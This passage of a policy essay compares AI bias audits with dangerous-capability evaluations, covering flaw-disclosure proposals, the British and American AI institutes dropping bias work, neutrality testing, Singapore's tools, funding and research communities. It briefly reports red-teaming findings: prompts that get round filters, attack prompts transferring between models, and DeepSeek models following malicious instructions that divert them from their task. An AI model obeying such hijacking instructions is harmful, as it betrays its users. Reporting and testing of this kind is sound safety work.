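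Another speaker, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure, in which developers publish a more detailed model card and an adjudication process determines whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. The hackers who tested OLMo at DEF CON in 2024 reported their findings to a panel through a similar process.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) made a fuller proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They define a flaw as any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so the term covers both a racial gap in hiring decisions and a prompt that gets round a filter. Their standard form has fields for the system and its version, a description of the flaw, the policy it violates, and its severity and prevalence. If the flaw has already harmed someone, the person reporting it also states when, where and how badly.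 Otherwise, they provide examples, the files needed to repeat the test, and a statistical argument that the flaw is real.

That last request makes the form much better suited to bias than any of the incident duties are. Karvonen and Marks could have filled it in for the racial gaps they found in three commercial models, without naming a victim or a date. The form would also work for a dangerous capability if its readers were restricted, since the files needed to repeat the test might also be those needed to misuse the model.

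The proposal's other main part is a disclosure coordination centre. A flaw in one model often exists in others. For example, attack prompts computed on an open model can also work on closed ones. Researchers now have to work out which companies are affected and contact each one. The centre would pass the report to all of them and coordinate when to publish the details, as similar bodies have done for software flaws for decades. Longpre and colleagues also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs and protect researchers who follow the rules, which builds on their earlier proposal for safe harbours.

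Adoption has been piecemeal. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give users and other third parties a clear way to report incidents, although a flaw that has harmed nobody may not qualify. On 4 November 2025, the European Commission issued a standard form for reporting serious incidents involving systemic-risk models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Developers fill in this form, not researchers. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still described the lack of standard reporting requirements as a significant gap and proposed their own template.

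AI developers coordinate more on dangerous capabilities than on bias. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement doesn't mention discrimination, so a researcher who finds the same racial gap in three companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

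## Institutions, standards and software that have served both

Several governments now separate work on dangerous capabilities from work on bias, much as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement does. Britain and the United States each set up a public institute to test AI, gave it some role in work on bias, and ended that role in 2025. The EU divided the work between its own institutions and national authorities. But Singapore kept both subjects in one programme.

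Bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations can use the same software without having anything else in common. Ministers and managers decide separately whether the two also share expertise, a mandate or a budget.

### Britain's institute sets bias aside

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, listed four priorities for testing: abilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. In February 2024 the institute gave racial bias as an example of the problems with current systems, citing research in which an image generator, asked for "a poor white person", produced mostly non-white faces. The test results it published that May for five language models covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards,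 but not bias.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On 24 February he wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" (Kyle, 2025). In a statement to Parliament the same day, he said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

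Both descriptions are partly right. Meyer (2025) recalled in Fortune that the institute had begun with a "partial focus" on societal risks, including bias, so ministers did remove something. But the published results suggest that it had done little on bias by then, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The change probably prevented future work more than it stopped existing work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

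In response to such concerns, Kyle said that other parts of the department dealt with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition with up to £400,000 to award. One of its four winning projects was about hiring software that screens CVs. But Kyle named no team that would test frontier models for bias.

The institute now works on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and crime. A team set up with the Home Office studies crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also still does some research on society. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its staff and academic colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with language models to measure how far the models changed their minds. Researchers who can run a trial of that size could certainly test whether a chatbot gives men and women different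 career advice, and the main obstacle is that the institute lacks a mandate to do so.

The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The institute's staff help run the report's secretariat, but there is little evidence that the institute caused the change. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, attributes it to extensive consultation and a wish to complement a new United Nations panel, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

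### Fairness leaves the American agreements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested for bias long before it had an AI institute. In 2019 it published results for 189 face-recognition algorithms, many of which wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risk lists fairness among the features of trustworthy AI.

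The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. NIST then had expertise in both bias and dangerous capabilities, though in different teams. The institute invited outside researchers to join a consortium, and the partner agreement encouraged them to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models.

In March 2025 NIST sent its partners a new agreement. According to Biometric Update, NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. WIRED reported that NIST also made reducing "ideological bias" a new priority for them.

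The deletions covered the vocabulary of both fields but affected their work differently. In June 2025 the Commerce Department re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where testing for dangerous capabilities continued under the heading of national security but fairness work got no comparable new heading. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

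The centre also helps federal agencies that buy AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to develop ways of evaluating "performance, security, and functionality". The announcement doesn't mention equal error rates, though an agency that used a chatbot to sort benefit claims might reasonably treat them as part of performance.

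By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope that the closer connection will bring more money.

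Partners can still publish, as the company Scale did in late October when it released DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Testing for political neutrality

The American government has meanwhile taken up a different kind of bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI", which restricts federal agencies to language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism" as partisan bias. The order's text also lists discrimination on the basis of race or sex.

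In December 2025 the head of the White House budget office, Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply the order. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency buying a language model must request:

- the developer's rules on acceptable use
- a model card, system card or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

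If the agency wants more, it can ask for the vendor's own bias tests and an account of how the vendor ran them. It can also ask whether the vendor uses red-teaming to look for bias. Vought gives the example of a bias test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. He advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights where they can. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

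GSA then wrote a standard contract clause. Its first draft, released in March 2026, would have given the government a single power to test a system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry (2026). EPIC (2026) and three other civil-society groups called the neutrality requirements ill-defined and asked GSA to remove them. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia raised concerns about parts of the revised draft, including the "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

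Neutrality testing does reuse a method from bias audits. Karvonen and Marks gave hiring models the same CV under different names. Anthropic's test of political bias uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. A tester can compare the two sides with the statistics of a bias audit. Suppose a model refuses 6 of 100 requests from the left and 15 of 100 matching requests from the right. It answered 94% and 85%, so the impact ratio is 0.85/0.94, or about 0.90. By the standard-error formula used for the hiring tool,

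$$\frac{0.15-0.06}{\sqrt{(0.15\times0.85+0.06\times0.94)/100}}\approx 2.1$$

The gap is statistically significant, although the ratio is well above four-fifths.

The two tests differ in what counts as the right answer. CVs that are identical except for the name deserve the same decision, so any consistent gap between the names is a fault. Paired political requests, however, always differ in content. If one user wants an essay arguing that a vaccine works and another wants one arguing that it doesn't, a truthful model will probably add more caveats to the second. Vought's two principles can therefore conflict, and somebody has to decide which pairs are fair comparisons. Neutrality tests and bias audits share a design and arithmetic, but they need different prompts, judges and standards for a good result.

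A good neutrality score is also weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate. An agency could cite the order's words about race and sex and ask a vendor to test for discrimination too, but Vought does not require agencies to do so.

CAISI also tested Chinese models for political slant. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes CAISI's evaluation of models from the developer DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, and the most secure of them was 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert it from its task.

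Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. The same page gives the model's scores on hacking tests. Comparing results by language resembles a bias audit, because it shows two groups of users getting different treatment for the same question.

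These evaluations are good evidence that one team can measure hacking ability and unequal answers in the same project. They don't show that CAISI would test American products for unequal answers, or check whether answers differ by race or sex. Its May 2026 evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model reported results for five areas of ability but no measure of slant.

### Singapore keeps them together, Brussels divides them

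Singapore's IMDA, which ran the two red-teaming challenges described earlier, launched a testing programme called AI Verify in 2022. Companies use it to check their own systems against 11 principles, including fairness, safety and security, and it sets no pass mark. The software tests fairness, robustness and explainability. For the other principles, the company answers questions about its procedures. For the hiring tool, a vendor would load the model and data on applicants whose sex it knows, use a decision tree to choose a fairness measure, and get a report.

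The original software worked on models that classify or predict, such as credit scorers. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that IMDA set up, released Project Moonshot for language models. A company can use this one program to run the stereotype test BBQ, tests of whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and prompts about chemical and biological weapons.

This is a case of one body serving both subjects with one mandate and one set of tools. But the dangerous-capability side is fairly shallow. Moonshot's weapons prompts mostly check whether a model refuses, which tests its safeguards rather than its capabilities, and running them doesn't require a helpful-only model or weeks of elicitation. Singapore has done more demanding security work through its AI safety institute, which is based at a university. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, the institute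 led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive data, while its British counterpart led those on hacking.

The EU's AI Office has legal authority over both bias and dangerous capabilities for some products, such as a hiring tool that a frontier developer builds on its own model and sells, but national authorities will oversee most hiring tools. Within the AI Office, one unit handles AI safety and another handles regulation and compliance. National equality bodies, which know discrimination law best, can ask the responsible authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if its documentation isn't enough to determine whether it discriminates.

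The office also buys expertise. A 2025 tender, worth about €9 million, had one lot for each of the Code of Practice's four risks, another for "sociotechnical" risks, and another for software to run the evaluations. A single budget paid for shared software and separate specialists, which is probably a sensible division.

### Why Britain and America changed course

The British and American changes came within weeks of each other, and political pressure from Washington is one possible explanation. On 11 February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI must stay free of ideological bias and warned against excessive regulation. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI, and Kyle renamed the British institute three days later. This sequence is consistent with American pressure, but also with a British decision made for domestic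 reasons. Kyle gave one such reason in his letter, that the public expects such an institute to work on security.

Another explanation is that dangerous-capability work crowded out work on bias. Kyle did announce the new criminal-misuse team in the same letter, but neither government has published figures showing that staff or money moved from one subject to the other. This explanation fits the American case especially badly, because the administration removed "AI safety" along with "AI fairness" and then added a requirement on political bias. It would have had no reason to do that if it had only wanted to save effort for weapons and hacking. A preference about which kinds of bias matter explains the American changes better.

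Singapore shows that a public body can keep both subjects, and CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that one team can test for both slant and hacking. These examples disprove any general claim that the two can't be combined, but the four cases can't show how often such combinations work, or whether either subject suffers from them. The British and American cases aren't independent of each other, and Singapore differs from both in size, politics and the kind of testing it does.

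A better comparison would use all ten founding members of the international network of AI institutes, formed in November 2024. Researchers could record which members had a remit for bias before and after 2025, and whether any change followed an election, a budget cut or neither. Ten is still a small sample, but including every founding member would avoid selecting governments because their stories are well known.

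### Inspect, one program for two kinds of test

The British institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use. A tester writes a task in three parts: a dataset of inputs, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a scorer. This structure fits both the CV test and the network break-in test.

| Part of the task | CVs with different names | Network break-in |
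| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | The same CVs under men's and women's names | One instruction with the stolen password |
| Solver | A single prompt with the employer's criteria | An agent with a command line in a sealed practice network |
| Scorer | Records yes or no | Checks for the random string |
| Summary of results | Selection rate for each group | Chance of at least one success in *k* tries |

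Inspect can already sort scores by group and estimate the chance of success over several tries. Calculating the impact ratio would take a few more lines of code. A public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect includes the bias benchmark BBQ as well as hacking challenges. The institute's software can therefore test for bias, even though its minister has told it not to focus on bias. Bias auditors and dangerous-capability evaluators can both use all of Inspect when they test a model by questioning it. It doesn't help with an audit of an employer's past decisions, because the auditor is counting records and never runs the model.

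Using Inspect well takes skill that the software doesn't supply. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for its tests of DeepSeek V4 and allowed it up to a million tokens, weighted by type, on each hacking challenge. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* notes that CAISI's scores on one widely used programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, surrounding software and token limits. If experienced testers get different results on a public test, a bias auditor who downloads Inspect shouldn't expect to measure hacking ability reliably. A hacking specialist testing for bias might well write CV prompts as bare as the ones that hid the racial gap in Karvonen and Marks's study.

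### What auditors' tools leave out

Inspect is one of a great many testing tools. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, catalogued roughly 400 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 people who do such audits. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit at which they help:

- discovering harms
- identifying standards
- getting information about how a system works
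- collecting data
- analysing performance
- communicating the results
- advocating for change

Many of the tools helped people set standards or evaluate a system, but far fewer helped them discover which harms to look for or get anyone to act on the results. The auditors also had trouble getting access to systems and data, a problem that software can do little about. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that the field needs to build more than evaluation tools.

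The interviews predate Inspect, so their findings can't be assumed to hold for evaluators of frontier models, but similar gaps seem to exist there. Inspect is also an evaluation tool, and it doesn't help an evaluator persuade a developer to delay a release. Some tools for the neglected stages could serve both fields, such as the common flaw-report form that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Tools for discovering harms would be harder to share, because rejected applicants and virologists know about different harms.

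### Certifying the company instead of the model

In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Any company that develops or uses AI can adopt it. The company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year.

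Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, and Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, both hold the certificate for the same standard. The assessment it requires of effects on people would cover discrimination for Workday, and could also cover help with weapons for Anthropic.

But the certifier checks that the company has a process and follows it. The standard sets no acceptable impact ratio or level of hacking ability, and the certifier doesn't have to test for either. Job applicants have been suing Workday for discrimination since 2023, and in May 2025 a federal judge let the age-discrimination claims proceed as a collective action. The court can't learn from the certificate whether the software disadvantaged older people, though the records Workday keeps to earn it might help.

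The companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 of July 2025, applies to the certifiers. It takes the general rules for bodies that certify management systems and adds requirements on AI expertise and on how much time an audit needs. It would therefore be a useful starting point for California's criteria under SB 813, alongside the specialist endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose.

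## Whether the two compete for money, researchers and attention

Two fields compete for something when its supply is limited and a gain for one causes a loss for the other. Bias auditors and capability evaluators can compete in this way for money and working hours. Both can use a program like Inspect without competing for it, because one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else.

Published figures usually show whether bias audits and capability evaluations gained or lost funding, but seldom why. Suppose a foundation cuts its annual spending on bias audits from $5 million to $1 million and raises its spending on capability evaluations from $2 million to $6 million. If it cut the audits to pay for the evaluations, the two competed. If its board had turned against bias work and would have cut the audits anyway, they lost the money for another reason. If a new donor had instead paid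 for the extra evaluations and the audits had kept their $5 million, neither would have lost funding.

### The distraction argument and its opposite

In spring 2023 several prominent researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Critics replied that such warnings drew attention and resources away from harms AI was already causing. These critics included the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, the editors of *Nature*, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Joy Buolamwini, who wrote *Gender Shades* with Gebru, said that putting hypothetical harms first redirects money and legislators' attention.

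Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that a dramatic subject can crowd out others even if nobody intends it to, because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what deserves it. Companies may also prefer to discuss future systems, because victims of a biased hiring tool can sue and a future catastrophe has no victims yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

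Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype and investment in AI
- public debates on AI policy in which technology executives dominate and call for self-regulation
- companies that steer discussion towards future risks
- politicians who write laws about future systems

The second premise is that these effects distract from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains the rise better than talk of existential risk does. Executives already had plenty of influence. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks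 from the largest models.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but allow for some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might prioritize cleaning its training data, which may do little about existential risk.

This is a useful way to take the argument apart, but it puts the whole burden of proof on the critics. A lack of evidence that warnings of catastrophe caused a loss isn't evidence that they caused none. The choice of bills has also dated. California passed a frontier law in 2025, and Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 before it had taken practical effect. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.)

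The opposite argument is that concern about one harm builds support for dealing with the other. Both groups want outsiders to have more power over the same companies, and they are more likely to get it if they push at the same time. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong about both public opinion and lobbying. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which benefited both groups even though they were mostly unwilling to work together. The order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities.

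The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs. If so, people campaigning against catastrophic risks have a reason to talk about present harms, though they could do so without funding bias audits.

When the two fields are allied, they can also suffer the same setbacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on both bias and dangerous capabilities. Some people who worry mainly about catastrophe now have their own complaint, that the association with fairness has made the word "safety" suspect in Washington.

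### What five headlines did to readers

The best experiment on the distraction argument is in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online surveys between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third surveys were American, and half of the participants in the second were British.

Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions. The first group's were about AI as an existential threat, the second's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are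 within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
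| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both results in the first row were still significant after the correction, as was the +0.18 in the second. If anything, reading about extinction made people think AI *more* capable of immediate harm.

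The second survey's estimate of −0.42 had a p-value of 0.051 after the correction, just short of the usual threshold, and the third survey did not repeat the fall. The third survey's p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, and so a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. That rules out a fall as large as the second survey's, at least for those participants and questions. But the two estimates are 0.53 points apart, or about two and a half standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. The British participants may explain the difference, or the questions may, because people in the second survey rated one statement of each type and people in the third rated them all. The results make a large distraction effect unlikely, but a small drop in how serious people think immediate harms are remains possible.

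The title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Survey answers also may not predict what an editor or a legislator will do. Someone filling in a survey can rate every harm 9 out of 10, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has less room there for other stories. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank outcomes in the first two surveys, which forces a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. They also measured opinions straight after a single set of headlines, whereas an editor or legislator hears the same warnings for years, often from lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly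 treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### Searches, headlines and a summit

Observational evidence is closer to real behaviour but worse at showing causes. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches, in which searches for "algorithmic bias" were about half a standard deviation higher after that spring's warnings than before. After controlling for general interest in AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.2 standard deviations for algorithmic bias (95% interval −0.03 to 0.39), a fall of 0.1 for AI ethics and a fall of 0.3 for copyright.

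These effects are small and point in different directions. The estimates are also reliable only if nothing else, such as a copyright lawsuit in the news at the time, drove the searches.

Counts of attention are also hard to interpret while a subject is growing. Suppose newspapers go from 100 articles about AI a month to 300, and the number about bias rises from 20 to 30. Bias has gained ten articles, but its share has fallen from 20% to 10%. That is a loss only if editors would have run more than 30 articles about bias had nobody mentioned extinction, and a count of published articles can't show that. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, but this doesn't show what those themes replaced.

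*Big bang, low bar* recounts that the question of whether AI could cause human extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected with existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

The two did compete for time at the summit, because a two-day meeting has room for only so many discussions. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit will naturally take up global problems, as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of habitats. A better reply may be that Britain would probably not have held the summit without the fear of catastrophe, so even one discussion of fairness was a gain.

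### Researchers who seldom write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "gender bias". They then used a language model to check the title and abstract of each match and discard papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers.

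If a paper matched $s$ safety terms and $e$ ethics terms, its score was

$$\frac{s}{s+e}$$

There were 2,874 safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 mixed papers (any score in between).

AI safety and AI ethics are much wider fields than dangerous-capability evaluations and bias audits. The safety terms include "testing" and "explainability", and the ethics terms include "copyright" and "job automation". A paper about testing a hiring model for gender bias could therefore be classified as mixed without mentioning a dangerous capability. Roytburg and Miller checked by hand a sample of the language model's decisions about which papers to keep and mostly agreed with them, but that check did not cover which side each paper belonged to.

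They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community. If the two communities are similar in size, random pairing would give about 50%.

The method itself produces part of that gap, because an author's label and links come from the same papers. When a fairness researcher and a hacking specialist write a paper together, its terms count towards both of their scores and bring those scores closer. An author whose papers contain only safety terms can't have a co-author whose papers contain only ethics terms, because their joint paper would have to meet both conditions. Every link between the communities must therefore involve somebody with a mixed record, and 51% of the authors in the network have one. Roytburg and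 Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but this doesn't correct for the effect. The two communities are probably separate, though less so than 83.1% suggests.

The other headline result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors rather than from anything particular to safety and ethics.

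They also measured what share of author pairs a chain of five links or fewer can connect. The share is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors, 16.9% for pairs with one author from each community, and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

None of this is evidence that the two fields compete. Separation may reduce competition, because people with different skills can't easily replace each other. The two fields together made up only 6.3% of the papers at these conferences, so a growing safety field could recruit researchers from outside both. To find out whether it does, someone would have to follow individual authors over time, count how many moved from ethics to safety, and check whether anyone replaced them.

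Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for removing the boundary by counting any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety research, which would include work on bias. They point out that such boundaries affect who works with whom and whom politicians consult. Their definition could help bias researchers qualify for money meant for "AI safety", but it could also create new competition, because bias auditors and capability evaluators would then apply for the same funds.

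### Foundations and their donors

AI safety gets far more private money than work on AI's present effects on society. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 12 other funders.

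On the other side, ten foundations announced a joint initiative called Humanity AI in October 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, it will spend $500 million over five years.

| Funder | Main subjects | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety, security, training of new researchers | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people | About $250 million expected in 2026 |
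| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | About $200 million expected in 2026 |
| Humanity AI | Democracy, work, education, the arts, security | $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year |

The 13 funders in Manifund's list add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, such as when one funder gives to another. Even so, the funding gap is very large. In May 2026 Humanity AI announced its first grants, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Gebru's research institute, DAIR, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, 320 times the size of each of those three grants.

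These totals don't show how spending on bias audits compares with spending on dangerous-capability evaluations, because Resolution does alignment research and Humanity AI also pays for journalism and for public discussions in libraries.

There is little sign that money moved from one side to the other, because the two have different funders. If Tuna and Moskovitz had never heard of AI catastrophe, they would more likely have spent the money on global health or farm animals, which Coefficient Giving also funds, than on bias audits. In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings about extinction, it gave $1.1 million over two years, raising its yearly support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Two grants don't prove much, but the second suggests that Ford was not abandoning work on present harms.

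The two more plausibly compete for donors who haven't yet chosen a cause. Coefficient Giving is preparing for what it calls a potential wave of new philanthropic money, and wants to build up the field now so that the field can use that money well. Longview advises rich donors on where to give. Someone with $50 million to spend on AI may well meet an adviser from the catastrophic-risk side first, because that side has more advisers. Either side could use the money, so any given to one would be unavailable to the other.

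One existing fund already divides a common pot. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its main 2026 round into three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Manifund reports $31.2 million for Freedom and $8.0 million for Fairness. But the donors didn't stick to a fixed total. The round recommended $63 million in all, after an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, so the success of one track didn't have to come out of another. (A grant in a track called Fairness isn't necessarily for a bias audit either.)

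### Grants that the government withdrew

Bias researchers have clearly lost public money. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, cancelled around 430 grants worth about $328 million. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. But the cancelled grants covered much more than AI bias. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) also lists projects on detecting deepfakes, election security and protecting physical infrastructure from cyberattack, as well as a scholarship programme for cybersecurity students.

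The government cut the cybersecurity scholarships, which it would not have done if it had wanted to move money from bias to security. The reasons on record are political. Higher Ed Dive reports that, in a lawsuit brought by University of California researchers, a handful of agencies confirmed that they had cut grants for projects that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The law firm Epstein Becker Green reads the appeal court's decision in the case, *Thakur v. Trump*, as forbidding the government to end grants merely because they are associated with diversity.

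Some funding has been restored, but not securely. According to Grant Witness (2026), which tracks these cuts, the government suspended 18 grants at the university's Berkeley campus in April 2026, including two that it had ended in 2025 and the court had reinstated. Suspensions don't appear in public grant records, so published totals probably understate the disruption.

The best evidence that money moved from one field to the other is AI Forge, which the NSF runs with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Manifund reports that it funds university research on interpreting, controlling and testing AI, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. The NSF is therefore paying for research on controlling AI after ending a grant on bias in medical information. But it would probably have ended that grant even without AI Forge. The evidence from the lawsuit suggests that the government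 withdrew money from subjects it disliked and later found money for one it wanted. The affected researchers still lost their grants, but opposing AI Forge wouldn't restore them.

### Teams inside companies

Companies seldom publish how many people work on bias or on dangerous capabilities, so most of the available evidence is news about teams they closed. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative-AI products.

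Microsoft's decision came before most of that spring's warnings about extinction, and the team was competing for resources with the company's products. Platformer, which broke the story, reported that a manager had told the team about heavy pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

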